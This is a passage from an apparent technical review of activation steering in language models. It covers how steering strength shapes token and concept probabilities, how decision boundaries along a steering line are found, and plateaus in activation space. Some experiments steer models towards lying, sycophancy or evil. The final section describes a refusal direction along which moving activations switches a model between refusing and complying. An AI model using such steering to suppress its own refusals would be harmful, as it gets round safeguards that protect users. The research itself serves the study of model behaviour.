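In the example with four outputs, the variance at t = 0 is 0.41. If the probabilities at that point were the true ones, a push of 0.5 would raise the cross-entropy by about 0.05. The researchers conclude that steering necessarily harms overall performance. That conclusion depends on perfect training. In an imperfect model, the derivative of the cross-entropy at t = 0 could be nonzero, and a small push in the right direction would then improve the model slightly.

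### The limit of a very strong push

In the simplified model, a very strong push concentrates all the probability on the tokens with the largest slope. A transformer behaves differently because it normalises its activations, and the difference appears even with two outputs. If the network divides h + tv by its length before the readout, the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits becomes (0.6t − 1.5)/√(t² + 5.2t + 10). As t grows, this approaches 0.6, so the probability of "yes" levels off at about 65%. As t decreases, the probability falls to 14% near t = −3.2 and then rises towards 35%. With normalisation, the probability of the output with the larger slope therefore no longer rises with t throughout.

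Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a general version for a push at any layer of a standard transformer. The push αv, where α is the strength, stays in the residual stream up to the last layer. It also changes the outputs that later layers add to the stream, but each layer normalises its input first, so these outputs stay within a fixed bound however large α becomes. The term αv eventually outweighs everything else in the stream, and the final normalisation removes its size but keeps its direction. The logits therefore approach those that the final normalisation and the readout would give for v alone, or for −v at large negative strengths. This limit does not depend on the prompt or the layers in between.

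The order of the tokens is therefore simple at the far ends of the line, even if it is complicated in the middle. In a model without added constants after the final normalisation, the token that eventually becomes most probable is the one whose readout row has the largest dot product with v, as it would be if v were added at the last layer. The limiting logits are finite, so the probability can remain spread over several tokens. Cross-entropy also levels off, whereas it would keep rising in the simplified model.

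### Measured curves for tokens and concepts

Early steering experiments measured the rising part of these curves. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) builds a vector from a single pair of prompts and examines how it changes the probabilities of individual next tokens. A post on the same method, *ActAdd: Steering Language Models Without Optimization*, reports that a vector for "wedding" made the model write more wedding-related words. A steady increase is compatible with the single-peak theorem if the steering strengths stay below the peak.

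von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, steered versions of Llama 2 and Mistral towards concepts such as truthfulness, humour and creativity. According to Taimeskhanov and colleagues, they found a tanh-like curve for the presence of a concept and a quadratic increase in cross-entropy. They also found that the probes that best detected a concept didn't necessarily give the best directions for steering, and that they could not elicit appropriateness at all.

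Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They used twelve concepts, including evil, joy, depression, lying, sycophancy and mathematics. For each concept, Gemma 3 12B generated 500 texts that expressed it. The contrasting texts were either 500 that expressed the opposite or 500 that the model under study produced from an empty prompt. The researchers averaged each set's activations at a chosen layer, took the difference between the two averages and usually added it at every position of the prompt.

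They then made three kinds of measurement:

- For single tokens, they plotted the change in probability after a fixed prompt. Each plot shows the eight tokens that were most likely at a strength of 200.
- For concepts, they sampled 32 completions of each of 12 prompts at every strength, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether each completion expressed the concept.
- For cross-entropy, they used a million tokens of web text.

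The results agreed with most of the predicted shapes. When the researchers steered middle or late layers, the probabilities of most plotted tokens rose to one peak and then fell, while a few kept rising. Most of the plotted tokens were related to the concept. Concept curves were mostly S-shaped, and cross-entropy was U-shaped near zero and flat at large strengths. The evidence on single tokens is narrower than the theorem because the plots include only tokens that have high probability under strong steering, and the curves match the predictions only in overall shape.

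Some results also did not match the prediction. At some layers and strengths, the most likely token was a punctuation mark such as a dash or a full stop, so the text degenerated and the concept curve was no longer S-shaped. Steering early layers gave erratic curves and tokens less related to the concept. Curves were less regular for lying than for joy, and Llama 2 was less consistent than other models. The researchers describe the prediction for concepts as "more often true than false".

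The simplified model and real models also differ in which tokens dominate at large strengths. In the simplified model, these are the tokens with the most extreme log-odds between target and other contexts. In real models, this held at the final layer but not in general at intermediate layers. A possible explanation is that the large-strength limit depends on the result of applying the readout directly to v. At an intermediate layer, this result can differ from the effect v has after the remaining layers have processed it.

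The judge caused some of the irregularities. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the concept curve rose early, dipped and rose again. They traced the early rise to completions with words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. A stricter judge prompt removed most of that rise. Three instruction-tuned judges from different families gave similar curves, but a small base model was unreliable as a judge.

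Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend choosing a strength by first finding the strength at which the output degenerates or stops depending on the prompt. One can then search below that point for the strength that makes the concept most frequent while cross-entropy stays within a set limit.

### Measured curves for pairs of answers

A choice between two answers allows a more direct test, because the softmax law predicts a straight line for their log-odds. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various statements, such as ones typical of a psychopath. They steered it towards the persona and also put up to 128 example answers in the prompt. The average log-odds of an answer that fitted the persona closely followed

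(slope × strength) + constant + (a term that grows with the number of examples)

This held for strengths between −3 and 3 on three sets of statements and between −1.5 and 1.5 on two others. The formula's predictions for data left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. Setting the log-odds to zero gives a decision boundary for the average response. The predicted and measured numbers of examples needed to reach this boundary at a given strength had a correlation of 0.97. The examples raise the intercept but don't change the slope. The fit was about as good on Llama 3.1 70B, but steering had no clear effect on some other models, such as Phi-4-mini.

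The nearly straight line in this experiment is an empirical finding that doesn't follow from the softmax law alone. "Yes" fits the persona for half of the statements and "no" fits it for the other half. If only a linear readout came after the steering, steering would raise "yes" relative to "no" by the same amount for every statement, making the fitting answer more likely for one half and less likely for the other. The later layers must therefore combine the steering with the content of the statement.

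At larger strengths, the probability of an answer that fits the persona returned to 50%, even with many examples in the prompt. The large-strength limit would produce this number, because a model that outputs "yes" with the same probability q for every statement, and "no" with probability 1 − q, fits the persona half the time on average, whatever q is. So the return to 50% need not mean that "yes" and "no" are equally likely.

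*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss of linearity in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers compared the probabilities of two complete answers to the same question, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite. The log-odds rose linearly at small strengths, then bent, then flattened. The researchers used the total probability of the two answers to measure how well the model still did its task, and this total was highest near zero strength. Fine-tuning the weights and scaling the change up or down gave curves of the same shape.

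Xu and colleagues suggest that the bend occurs because a strong push moves the activation away from the region that the later layers were trained to handle. They multiply a straight line by a decay factor, (1 + (t − t₀)²/L)^(−p), where t₀, L and p are fitted separately for positive and negative strengths. The formula explains more than 95% of the variation in most settings, but it has nine adjustable parameters, so a good fit is weak evidence for the explanation. With p = ½, the factor has exactly the form produced by dividing by the length of h + tv. Final normalisation alone could therefore produce a linear stretch, a bend and a plateau, although these experiments steered middle layers, where other causes may contribute.

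A single slope is a sensible summary within the near-linear range. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) ranks datasets by a "steerability score", the slope of a line fitted to the average logit difference at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. If only a linear readout followed the push, this slope would be b_i − b_j for every prompt. The score would be misleading over a range wide enough to include the plateau, because the fitted slope would shrink as the range grew.

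In *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), researchers steered a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to acknowledge what users had shared instead of offering feedback on it. On 60 prompts that called for acknowledgement, the success rate was 65% without steering, 82% at a strength of 0.5 and 98% at a strength of 1. A logistic curve through the values at 0 and 1 would give about 91% at 0.5, which is inside the reported interval of 72 to 92%. The data are therefore compatible with the predicted logistic shape but too few to confirm it. The text was no longer coherent at a strength of 1.5, and the researchers excluded that setting.

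*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) used automated evaluators to score steered text at strengths from 1 to 20. The expression of most traits rose, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while coherence fell throughout. Only a minority of traits, mainly ones of style and formatting, benefited from stronger steering. These results conflict with a steadily rising concept probability, though differences in scoring may explain part of the disagreement. The judge used by Taimeskhanov and colleagues accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense, so a model that repeated "happiness" would still count as expressing joy. An evaluator looking for a trait in a readable answer could reasonably give the same text a low score.

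## How are the boundaries found when nonlinear layers follow?

Most of the steering experiments above changed the activations at a middle layer, so many nonlinear layers followed before the readout. If those layers use ReLU and are otherwise affine, each logit is piecewise linear along the direction, and an algorithm can list every boundary. In a transformer, the logits follow smooth curves, and it is much harder to be sure that every boundary has been found.

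### How a straight line bends

An affine layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a constant vector c, so it maps the line h + tv to the line (Wh + c) + tWv. ReLU then sets every negative coordinate to zero. Each coordinate has the form p + qt, so it changes sign at most once, at t = −p/q. Between neighbouring sign changes, each coordinate is either unchanged or zero throughout, so the layer's output is affine in t. Each such interval is a linear piece, and breakpoints separate the pieces.

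Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a toy network that computes a loan-approval score and a premium from a person's age and income. They vary the input linearly from age 20 and an income of $30,000 (t = 0) to age 30 and an income of $50,000 (t = 1). Before ReLU, the network's two units have the values −1 + 3t and 4 − 6t, which change sign at t = 1/3 and t = 2/3.

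Suppose the two results after ReLU are scores for two classes, "approve" and "surcharge". The last column of the table gives their sum.

| Stretch of t | Units above zero | "approve" | "surcharge" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | second | 0 | 4 − 6t | 4 − 6t |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | both | −1 + 3t | 4 − 6t | 3 − 3t |
| 2/3 to 1 | first | −1 + 3t | 0 | −1 + 3t |

The classes tie where −1 + 3t = 4 − 6t, which gives t = 5/9, or an age of about 25.6. "Surcharge" wins before that point and "approve" wins after it. The decision boundary lies inside the middle piece, where no unit switches on or off, and the winning class does not change at either breakpoint.

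We now add a readout with two outputs, E and F. E's logit is the sum in the last column, and F's logit is always 1.5. E's logit falls from 4 to 1 at t = 2/3, then rises to 2, so E has the higher logit below t = 1/2 and above t = 5/6, and F has the higher logit in between. With only a linear readout, an output that stopped having the highest logit could never have it again as t increased. This still holds within each linear piece, so an output can have the highest logit on at most one interval per piece.

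Beyond the last breakpoint, every logit is again a straight line. Its slope is the logit that the remaining layers would give for v alone if all their added constants were zero. In the example, the direction gives the two units the values 3 and −6, ReLU turns these into 3 and 0, and E's final slope is 3. Because these slopes don't depend on the base point, a large enough push gives the same winner for every input, unless two outputs tie for the largest slope.

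### Listing every piece exactly

Sotoudeh and Thakur's algorithm, ExactLine, finds all the pieces on a line segment by working through the network one layer at a time. It keeps a sorted list of points on the segment, starting with only the two endpoints.

1. Compute the layer's affine part at every point on the list.
2. On each piece between neighbouring points, take each unit's value q at the left end and r at the right end. The unit crosses zero at the fraction −q/(r − q) of the way along the piece. Discard fractions outside the range from 0 to 1.
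3. Add the crossing points to the list, sort it, and apply ReLU at every point.
4. Treat each of the resulting pieces as a line segment of its own and repeat the procedure for the next layer.
5. After the readout, draw a straight line for each output between its logits at neighbouring points, and find the upper envelope on each piece. The ties on the envelope are the decision boundaries.

Affine maps preserve ratios along a line, so one can convert a fraction into a value of t. For example, the point halfway between two points in a later layer comes from the point halfway between the corresponding points on the original segment.

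Adding a second ReLU layer to the toy network shows the recursion. The layer has one unit, whose input is the sum of the first two units minus 1.5. On the first piece, this input falls from 2.5 to 0.5. It would reach zero 1.25 of the way along the piece, which is past the end, so there is no crossing. On the middle piece, it falls from 0.5 to −0.5 and crosses zero halfway, at t = 1/2. On the last piece, it rises from −0.5 to 0.5 and crosses again at t = 5/6. A unit in the first layer can add only one breakpoint, but this unit adds two because its input already has a bend.

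ExactLine was written for lines between two inputs, such as two images, but its proof requires only that the function be a chain of piecewise linear layers. The layers after a hidden layer form such a chain, with the activation h as their input, so the algorithm can also run from h + t₀v to h + t₁v. If the network has connections that bypass the hidden layer, their contributions are constant in t.

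With d units in each ReLU layer, one layer can cut a piece into at most d + 1 parts, so there are at most (d + 1)^l pieces after l layers. Sotoudeh and Thakur write this bound as O(d^l). For a fixed number of layers, it is polynomial in the width. Max-pooling layers, which output the largest value in each group of inputs, need a different step 2. The algorithm computes which input will next become the largest, as in tracing an upper envelope.

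In experiments, ExactLine often took seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. It took over an hour on networks built for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, mostly because of max-pooling. The implementation uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so a breakpoint can be slightly misplaced. The method is "exact" in the sense that it covers every point on the line, up to rounding.

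Sotoudeh and Thakur applied the method to a network trained to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. They varied the distance to an approaching aircraft along a line and recorded the recommended turn. The network recommended "weak left" along most of one stretch, but the stretch also contained a region of "strong left" that a plot of sampled points did not show. By combining many lines, they also found an area behind the aircraft where the network could recommend a weak left turn towards an intruder on the left. Denser sampling could have revealed both, but they point out that there is no clear way to know in advance how dense it has to be.

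### How many pieces does a line cross?

Under the polynomial bound, three layers of 64 units could still give about 275,000 pieces. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves that if depth can grow as well, checking whether a network's output stays in a given range is NP-hard, even with a single input and a single output. This is compatible with ExactLine's bound because the bound grows exponentially with the number of layers.

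Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, describe a construction by Telgarsky that uses depth to produce a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth from only 3n + 4 units. When they added a small amount of random noise to the network's weights, most of the teeth disappeared.

*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proved that in a randomly initialised network, the average number of pieces on a line segment is proportional to the number of units times the length of the segment. Intuitively, each unit adds a roughly constant number of breakpoints because its input usually doesn't cross its threshold many times. The paper also counted the pieces exactly in small networks learning to recognise handwritten digits, on lines through the origin and a training image. The count started close to the number of units, or roughly 200 for three layers of 64 units. It dipped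 slightly early in training, then rose again, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value. *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions* (2023) repeated the count with three sizes of network and got similar results.

No such theorem exists for trained networks, and the number of pieces also depends on the direction. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that lines from an image towards an adversarial example, a slightly altered copy that the network misclassifies, crossed more pieces per unit of length than lines in random directions. A steering vector isn't a random direction either, so a line along it could also cross more pieces than average. Even thousands of pieces would be manageable. Three of their image classifiers averaged about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces on lines between a black image and a test photograph.

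### Polytopes in activation space

The pieces on a line are slices through larger regions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes how the ReLU units after a layer divide its activation space into polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides. The same units are on throughout a polytope, so the rest of the network acts as a single affine function there. The paper labels each polytope with a binary code for which units are on. Along the loan example's line, the codes are 01, 11 and 10. Neighbouring polytopes usually differ in one unit, so they apply similar functions.

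The researchers proposed that a direction has a stable meaning only as long as the activation doesn't cross many polytope boundaries. They tested this on an image classifier by multiplying its hidden activations by a growing factor, which moves each activation along the line through the origin. For an image of a cougar, the prediction changed to cheetah, even though the direction of the activation stayed the same. Breakpoints were densest about halfway between the origin and the original activation and became rarer as the activation grew. But the predicted class kept changing at large scales, where breakpoints were few, and the researchers regard their hypothesis as only partly confirmed. The class can change without a breakpoint, as in the loan example, where the winner changes in the middle of a piece. A long move through one piece can change the logits more than crossing several breakpoints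 does.

They estimated the density of breakpoints between two images by counting the units whose on-off state differed and dividing by the distance between the activations. In the trained network, this density was slightly higher for images of different classes than for images of the same class, and the difference grew in later layers. The count misses any unit that switches on and off again between the two images, but interpolating between them gave a similar result. The density of breakpoints is therefore only weak evidence of where a decision boundary lies, and one still has to calculate where the class outputs tie.

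### Grids and bisection in transformers

ExactLine can't be used on an ordinary transformer, because the logits aren't piecewise linear in t. Attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens, multiplies activations by each other, so the product contains t² if t affects both factors. Softmax then turns the products into weights, normalisation divides by a length that changes with t, and most language models use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. The logits are still continuous in t, but they have no finite list of breakpoints from which to compute the ties.

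The usual substitute is to run the later layers at each value of t on the evenly spaced grid mentioned earlier. If neighbouring grid points have different winners, at least one boundary lies between them. If they have the same winner, there may be no boundary between them, or another output may win somewhere in between. A grid with a spacing of 0.1 and a random starting offset has only a 20% chance of hitting a stretch 0.02 wide.

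A grid fine enough to estimate the average gradient along a line can still miss a narrow winning region, because such a region has almost no effect on the average. On their image classifiers, Sotoudeh and Thakur typically needed between 130 and 280 evenly spaced samples with simple sums to estimate this average to within 5%, although the lines had thousands of pieces.

*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) sampled points along lines between pairs of images. For most pairs, both images were far from the boundary and the line crossed it once, but some lines gave much more complicated curves. A coarse grid would therefore be right most of the time, which makes the exceptions easy to overlook.

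Bisection locates a boundary more precisely once a grid has bracketed it. Each step tests the midpoint of the bracket and keeps a half whose ends have different winners. Ten steps reduce a bracket of 0.1 to less than 0.0001. But bisection can't start unless the ends of the bracket have different winners. In the example with E and F, E wins at both t = 0 and t = 1, so a search from those points finds nothing.

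Bisection can also stop before finding every boundary when there are more than two outputs. In the earlier example with A, B and C, A wins at t = −1 and C wins at t = 2. B wins at the midpoint, t = 0.5, so each half contains a boundary. Ordinary bisection keeps only one half and misses the boundary in the other. Searching every half whose ends have different winners finds both, but it still misses a region that lies between two tested points with the same winner.

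### Stretches that cannot contain a boundary

A limit on how fast the logits can change makes it possible to rule out hidden regions. Let m be the margin at t₀, and suppose that moving one unit along the line changes the winner's lead over any other output by at most L. At a distance δ from t₀ the lead is still at least m − Lδ. No boundary can therefore lie within

m / L

of t₀. The number L is a Lipschitz constant for the lead. If L instead limits the change in each single logit, the lead can shrink twice as fast, and the guaranteed distance is m/(2L).

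In the example with E and F, the margin never changes faster than 6 per unit of t. It is 2.5 at t = 0, so there is no boundary between t = 0 and t = 2.5/6, or about 0.417. At t = 0.417 the margin is 0.25, which rules out a boundary for another 0.042. From then on, each step covers half the remaining distance to the boundary at 0.5. The steps never reach it, so the search has to stop a small distance away, jump past the boundary and continue from the other side. This produces stretches certified to contain no boundary, separated by short gaps that contain all the boundaries.

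A useful L is hard to find. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) gives the standard rules. If two functions have constants L₁ and L₂, their sum has a constant of at most L₁ + L₂, and applying one after the other gives a constant of at most L₁L₂. A residual block adds its output to its input, so if the function computing that output has a constant of 1, the block can double a change. With 32 such blocks the limit is 2³², or about 4.3 billion, and a margin of 10 would guarantee only that the boundary is at least about two billionths away. Real networks almost never amplify a change by the maximum amount at every layer, so the true distance is probably far greater.

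Standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant, according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), because its sensitivity grows with input size and sequence length. It does have a local constant on any bounded region, which is enough in principle for a finite steering range. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov et al., 2025) derives a tighter bound on this constant that depends on how the attention weights are distributed. Other researchers have changed the attention mechanism to make it Lipschitz. But *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of work on Lipschitz networks, says that no known transformer has certified distances comparable to those of convolutional image models.

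Only the rate of change along the chosen direction matters here, and it can be much smaller than the limit over all directions. One could estimate this rate from differences between grid points to help decide where to sample more densely. The estimate gives no guarantee, since the steepest change may lie between two grid points.

### What current verification tools can do

Verification software can check a whole stretch of the line less wastefully. It computes a range that is certain to contain the output for every t in the stretch. If the winner's lead is positive throughout that range, the stretch contains no boundary.

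A simple version bounds each unit over an interval. Between t = 0.6 and t = 0.75, the first loan unit is at most 1.25 and the second is at most 0.4, so E's logit is at most 1.65. This is above F's 1.5, so the test is inconclusive. F actually wins throughout the interval, but the bound is too high because the two units reach their largest values at opposite ends. Splitting the interval at 0.65 lowers the bound to 1.35 in both halves, which proves that F wins in each. A successful test is always reliable, but a test can fail just because the bound is too loose.

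CROWN, an established verifier, reduces this looseness by bounding each ReLU between two straight lines and carrying those lines through the network. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied it along lines between two images. They trained small networks to steer a simulated car, the largest with about 102,000 ReLU units. At many camera positions, they used a single number s, from 0 to 1, to blend a clear image into one with fog, darkness or low sun. They divided the range of s into 16 parts and bounded the steering in each. With only four parts, one of the bounds was 7% above the safety tolerance.

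On one of the two roads, a model trained only in clear conditions appeared safe at both ends of the line. Its average steering deviation was 69% of the tolerance in full fog and 37% in full low sun. But CROWN did not certify either case, and a search for the worst single strength found deviations of 101% of the tolerance at s = 0.41 for fog and 187% at s = 0.60 for low sun. The researchers use these peaks to explain why the car left its lane in both conditions, which is doubtful because those laps used full fog and full low sun, where the deviation was within the tolerance. The peaks do show that testing only the ends of a line can miss its worst point, but nobody has yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths.

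A verifier can also improve bisection. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a search for the largest distance at which a network's output is certain to stay the same. At each step, the verifier checks all inputs up to a given distance instead of a single input. On a line map, this search would bracket the nearest boundary, as long as every query finishes within its time limit, whereas ordinary bisection might find a farther one inside its bracket.

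For transformers, the verifier also has to bound the products inside attention. If q is at least q_min and k is at most k_max, then (q − q_min)(k_max − k) can't be negative. Multiplying this out gives

qk ≤ k_max·q + q_min·k − q_min·k_max

whose right-hand side is linear in q and k. The opposite limits give a second bound of the same form. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, mix the two bounds and adjust the mixture to raise the guaranteed margin. They tested the method on ten text classifiers with one to six layers. In the six-layer models it certified changes to a word up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method could. The models they trained used a simplified normalisation that leaves out the variance, which is a significant departure from most language models.

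*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) bounds the softmax step and proves that its bound is the tightest possible when the verifier knows only an interval for each attention score. The paper tests the bound on attention models for small images. A more general approach to smooth activation functions is to replace them with straight pieces and track the error. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) does this to obtain guaranteed output ranges.

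*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closest to certifying a line map, because it verifies what happens when internal activations take any value in a continuous range. It acknowledges that verification remains limited for state-of-the-art models. None of these tools has been shown to certify a steering line in a large language model. Maps for such models currently depend on a grid and bisection, and readers need to know the grid spacing.

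### When the output is a whole text

A language model usually answers with many tokens, so a researcher has to decide what counts as the output. Different choices can give different boundaries for the same steering experiment.

The simplest output to track is the first token. This takes one run of the model at each t, and the token's logits change smoothly. But several tokens can express the same answer. If "Yes" has a probability of 30%, "yes" 25% and "No" 40%, then "No" is the most likely token, although the two spellings of yes total 55%. Grouping the spellings therefore moves the boundary. Comparing only the answer letters A to D in a multiple-choice test also moves it, because A can become more likely than B at a point where the model would begin with "The" or a refusal.

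The first token can also indicate a different answer from the full text. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that, on multiple-choice questions, the first token was a poor guide to the text answers of instruction-tuned models and was more sensitive to prompt format than those answers were. *Look at the Text* (2024) gives an example from Llama 2 7B Chat. These models are now old, and newer ones may follow a requested format more reliably, but a first-token map still needs checking against some full answers.

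A second option is to let the model write its response and extract the answer from it. If the model always picks the most probable token, each t gives one fixed text. The text changes wherever a different token has the largest logit at any position, and the model then continues from different words. Many of these changes don't affect the answer, as when "The answer is B" becomes "I would choose B". The answer can also change while the first token stays the same, as when "The answer is B" becomes "The answer is C". A map of first tokens and a map of extracted answers may therefore have no boundary in common. Responses in which the software finds no answer need their own category.

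For a fixed text, dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant still gives a guaranteed distance at each token, and the whole text is guaranteed to stay the same only up to the smallest of these distances. A 200-token response will often contain at least one near-tie between two phrasings, so this smallest distance can be tiny even if the answer itself is stable.

Traits such as honesty or joy have no answer to extract, so researchers often use another model as a judge to label the text. The boundary then depends on the judge as well as the model under study, as the effect of a stricter judge prompt in the "evil" experiment shows. Researchers who save the texts can apply a different judge later and see which boundaries move.

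If the model samples its tokens, the same t can produce different answers, so one can define the boundary as the t at which an answer's probability passes 50%. With 32 samples at each t, an estimated probability near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Because of this error, bisection can easily discard the half of the range that contains the boundary. Fitting a curve to samples from the whole range is safer, because one unlucky set of samples has less influence on the result.

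## Do language models change their output gradually or abruptly between two activations?

Most experiments on language models have found that the output changes abruptly between two activations. Moving away from the activation of an ordinary prompt barely changes the output at first, then changes it quickly over a small part of the line. In principle, the change could also be gradual, because the two logits that tie at a decision boundary can stay close to each other over a long stretch of the line. The evidence comes from a handful of studies since 2024. Stefan Heimersheim co-wrote most of them, though a separate group found similar patterns in 2026.

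### Plateaus in GPT-2

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, ran GPT-2 small on ten-token passages of web text and rotated the last token's activation near the start of the network in a random direction by up to 180°, keeping its length constant. They measured the resulting change in next-token probabilities with the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. For activations from real text, the divergence barely rose until the rotation reached about 40°, by which point the activation had moved 68% of its own length. This flat region is called an activation plateau. For artificial activations drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones, the divergence rose immediately.

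The KL divergence initially grows with the square of the push, so a flat start is unremarkable by itself. In the earlier example, the logits of "yes" and "no" are exactly linear in t, yet a tenth of the way from t = 0 to t = 5 the KL divergence is less than 1% of its final value. The contrast with artificial activations is better evidence, as is the researchers' second measure, the distance between late-layer activations, which would grow in proportion to the push in a linear network.

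The researchers also found that a push towards another real activation left the plateau earlier than a push in a random direction. Heimersheim later noted that he had become less confident in this result, because much of the difference might come from how he had chosen the random directions. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim introduced a better baseline for such comparisons and applied it to sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The approximation errors had seemed to disturb the output unusually strongly, but they did not when compared with the new baseline.

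### Stable regions in OLMo and Qwen2

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved in a straight line from one prompt's activation to another's:

1. Run the model on two prompts and save the activation of each after the first layer, at the last token. Call these A and B.
2. Run the first prompt again, but replace its saved activation with A + t(B − A). Repeat this for 50 evenly spaced values of t from 0 to 1.
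3. Each time, measure the distance d(t) between the activation after the last layer and its value in the unmodified run.
4. Plot d(t)/d(1), which starts at 0 and ends at 1.

In this experiment, t is the fraction of the way from A to B, so the steering strength is t times the distance between them.

The researchers first tried six hand-written pairs of prompts on Qwen2 0.5B. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was" followed by "very" or "in", for which the model's most likely next words were "quiet" and "a" respectively. The curves for this pair and two other dissimilar ones were flat near both ends and jumped sharply in between. For three similar pairs, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curves were close to straight lines. The researchers infer that dissimilar prompts lie in different "stable regions" and that similar prompts usually share one. The contrast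 was weaker in larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because they distinguish more finely between similar prompts.

They then used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books to test OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. The jump in the median curve was steeper in larger models. In randomly initialised OLMo models the curves were nearly straight, and they became steeper with training. This steepening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion-parameter one.

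A steeper median could mean that individual boundaries sharpen or that more pairs have a boundary between them. To investigate, the researchers plotted two-dimensional slices through three activations and coloured each point by how closely its output resembled the output at each of those activations. During training, the slices changed from smooth gradients to patches of solid colour with narrow borders, and in some slices a region seemed to split. Both processes may therefore contribute to the steeper median.

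The stable regions appear to be much larger than the polytopes described earlier. In the last layer of Qwen2 0.5B, hundreds or thousands of gates (units that scale other units' outputs) had opposite signs at the two ends of a line with only one visible jump. This count excludes other layers and gates that changed sign and then changed back. The gates are smooth, so a sign change is only the nearest equivalent of a breakpoint, but the result still supports the earlier conclusion that breakpoints are a poor guide to where the output changes.

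Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models. They name Gemma as an exception but don't show its curves. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found plateaus in Gemma 2 9B and similar results in five models from other families. They rotated activations towards concept directions instead of moving them between the activations of two prompts, so the disagreement could be due to the method or to the version of Gemma.

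### Does a jump mark a decision boundary?

The curves are hard to interpret partly because each is scaled by its own endpoint. Suppose the output moves 10 units between two similar prompts and 200 units between two dissimilar ones. At t = 0.2, a straight curve for the similar pair means the output has changed by 2 units. If the curve for the dissimilar pair has risen to only 2%, it looks flat, but the output has changed by 4 units. A flat stretch therefore shows only that the output changes slowly compared with the rest of the same line.

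The distance is also measured only from the output at A. Where the curve is flat near B, the output could still be changing while staying equally far from A's output. The two-dimensional slices partly address this by using three reference outputs.

The earlier tokens in the modified run always come from the first prompt. For the 1,000 unrelated pairs, this means that at t = 1 the model combines B with a context that didn't produce it, so its output is not the output for the second prompt. The hand-written pairs avoid this problem because their prompts differ only in the last token.

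A large movement of the final activation can leave the top token unchanged, since it may mostly affect the probabilities of unlikely tokens. A tiny movement can change the top token if the two highest logits are nearly equal. For three dissimilar pairs, Janiak and colleagues plotted the logit of B's top token minus that of A's top token, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This difference jumped much as the distance did. Before rescaling, it must be negative at A and positive at B, so if nearly all of the change happens in the jump, the two logits are probably equal at some point during the jump. The plot doesn't show whether a third token has a higher logit than both somewhere between A and B.

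Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, came closer to testing this directly. They moved activations of Llama 3.1 8B around a circle centred on the origin, which keeps their length constant, and measured "speed", the distance the output of layers 16 to 19 moves per unit of rotation. Measuring speed detects sideways movement that measuring distance from one endpoint can miss. Along a direction from English to Chinese, they found two stretches of low speed with a peak between them. The most likely token at each point was English in one stretch and Chinese in the other.

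This is good evidence that the peak in speed coincides with a change of language, but weaker evidence about individual tokens, since a low-speed stretch can contain several top-ranked tokens in the same script. For this measurement, the researchers also removed the preceding text from the model's context, leaving only a start-of-sequence marker, so the boundaries could lie elsewhere in ordinary use.

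### Plateaus along shared directions

Janiak and colleagues chose a new line for each pair of prompts, whereas steering uses the same direction for many inputs. We therefore can't infer from a jump in output between two prompts that the output also jumps along a direction for refusal or honesty, or that any such jump occurs in the same place for every prompt.

Finlayson and colleagues tested two shared directions, one of which was the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Along this direction, activations from the model's refusals and from its compliant answers tended to lie in separate low-expansion regions, which the researchers call basins. In one example, they moved only the first token of the answer to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin, and the model refused to answer. Later tokens fell in the refusal basin without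 further steering.

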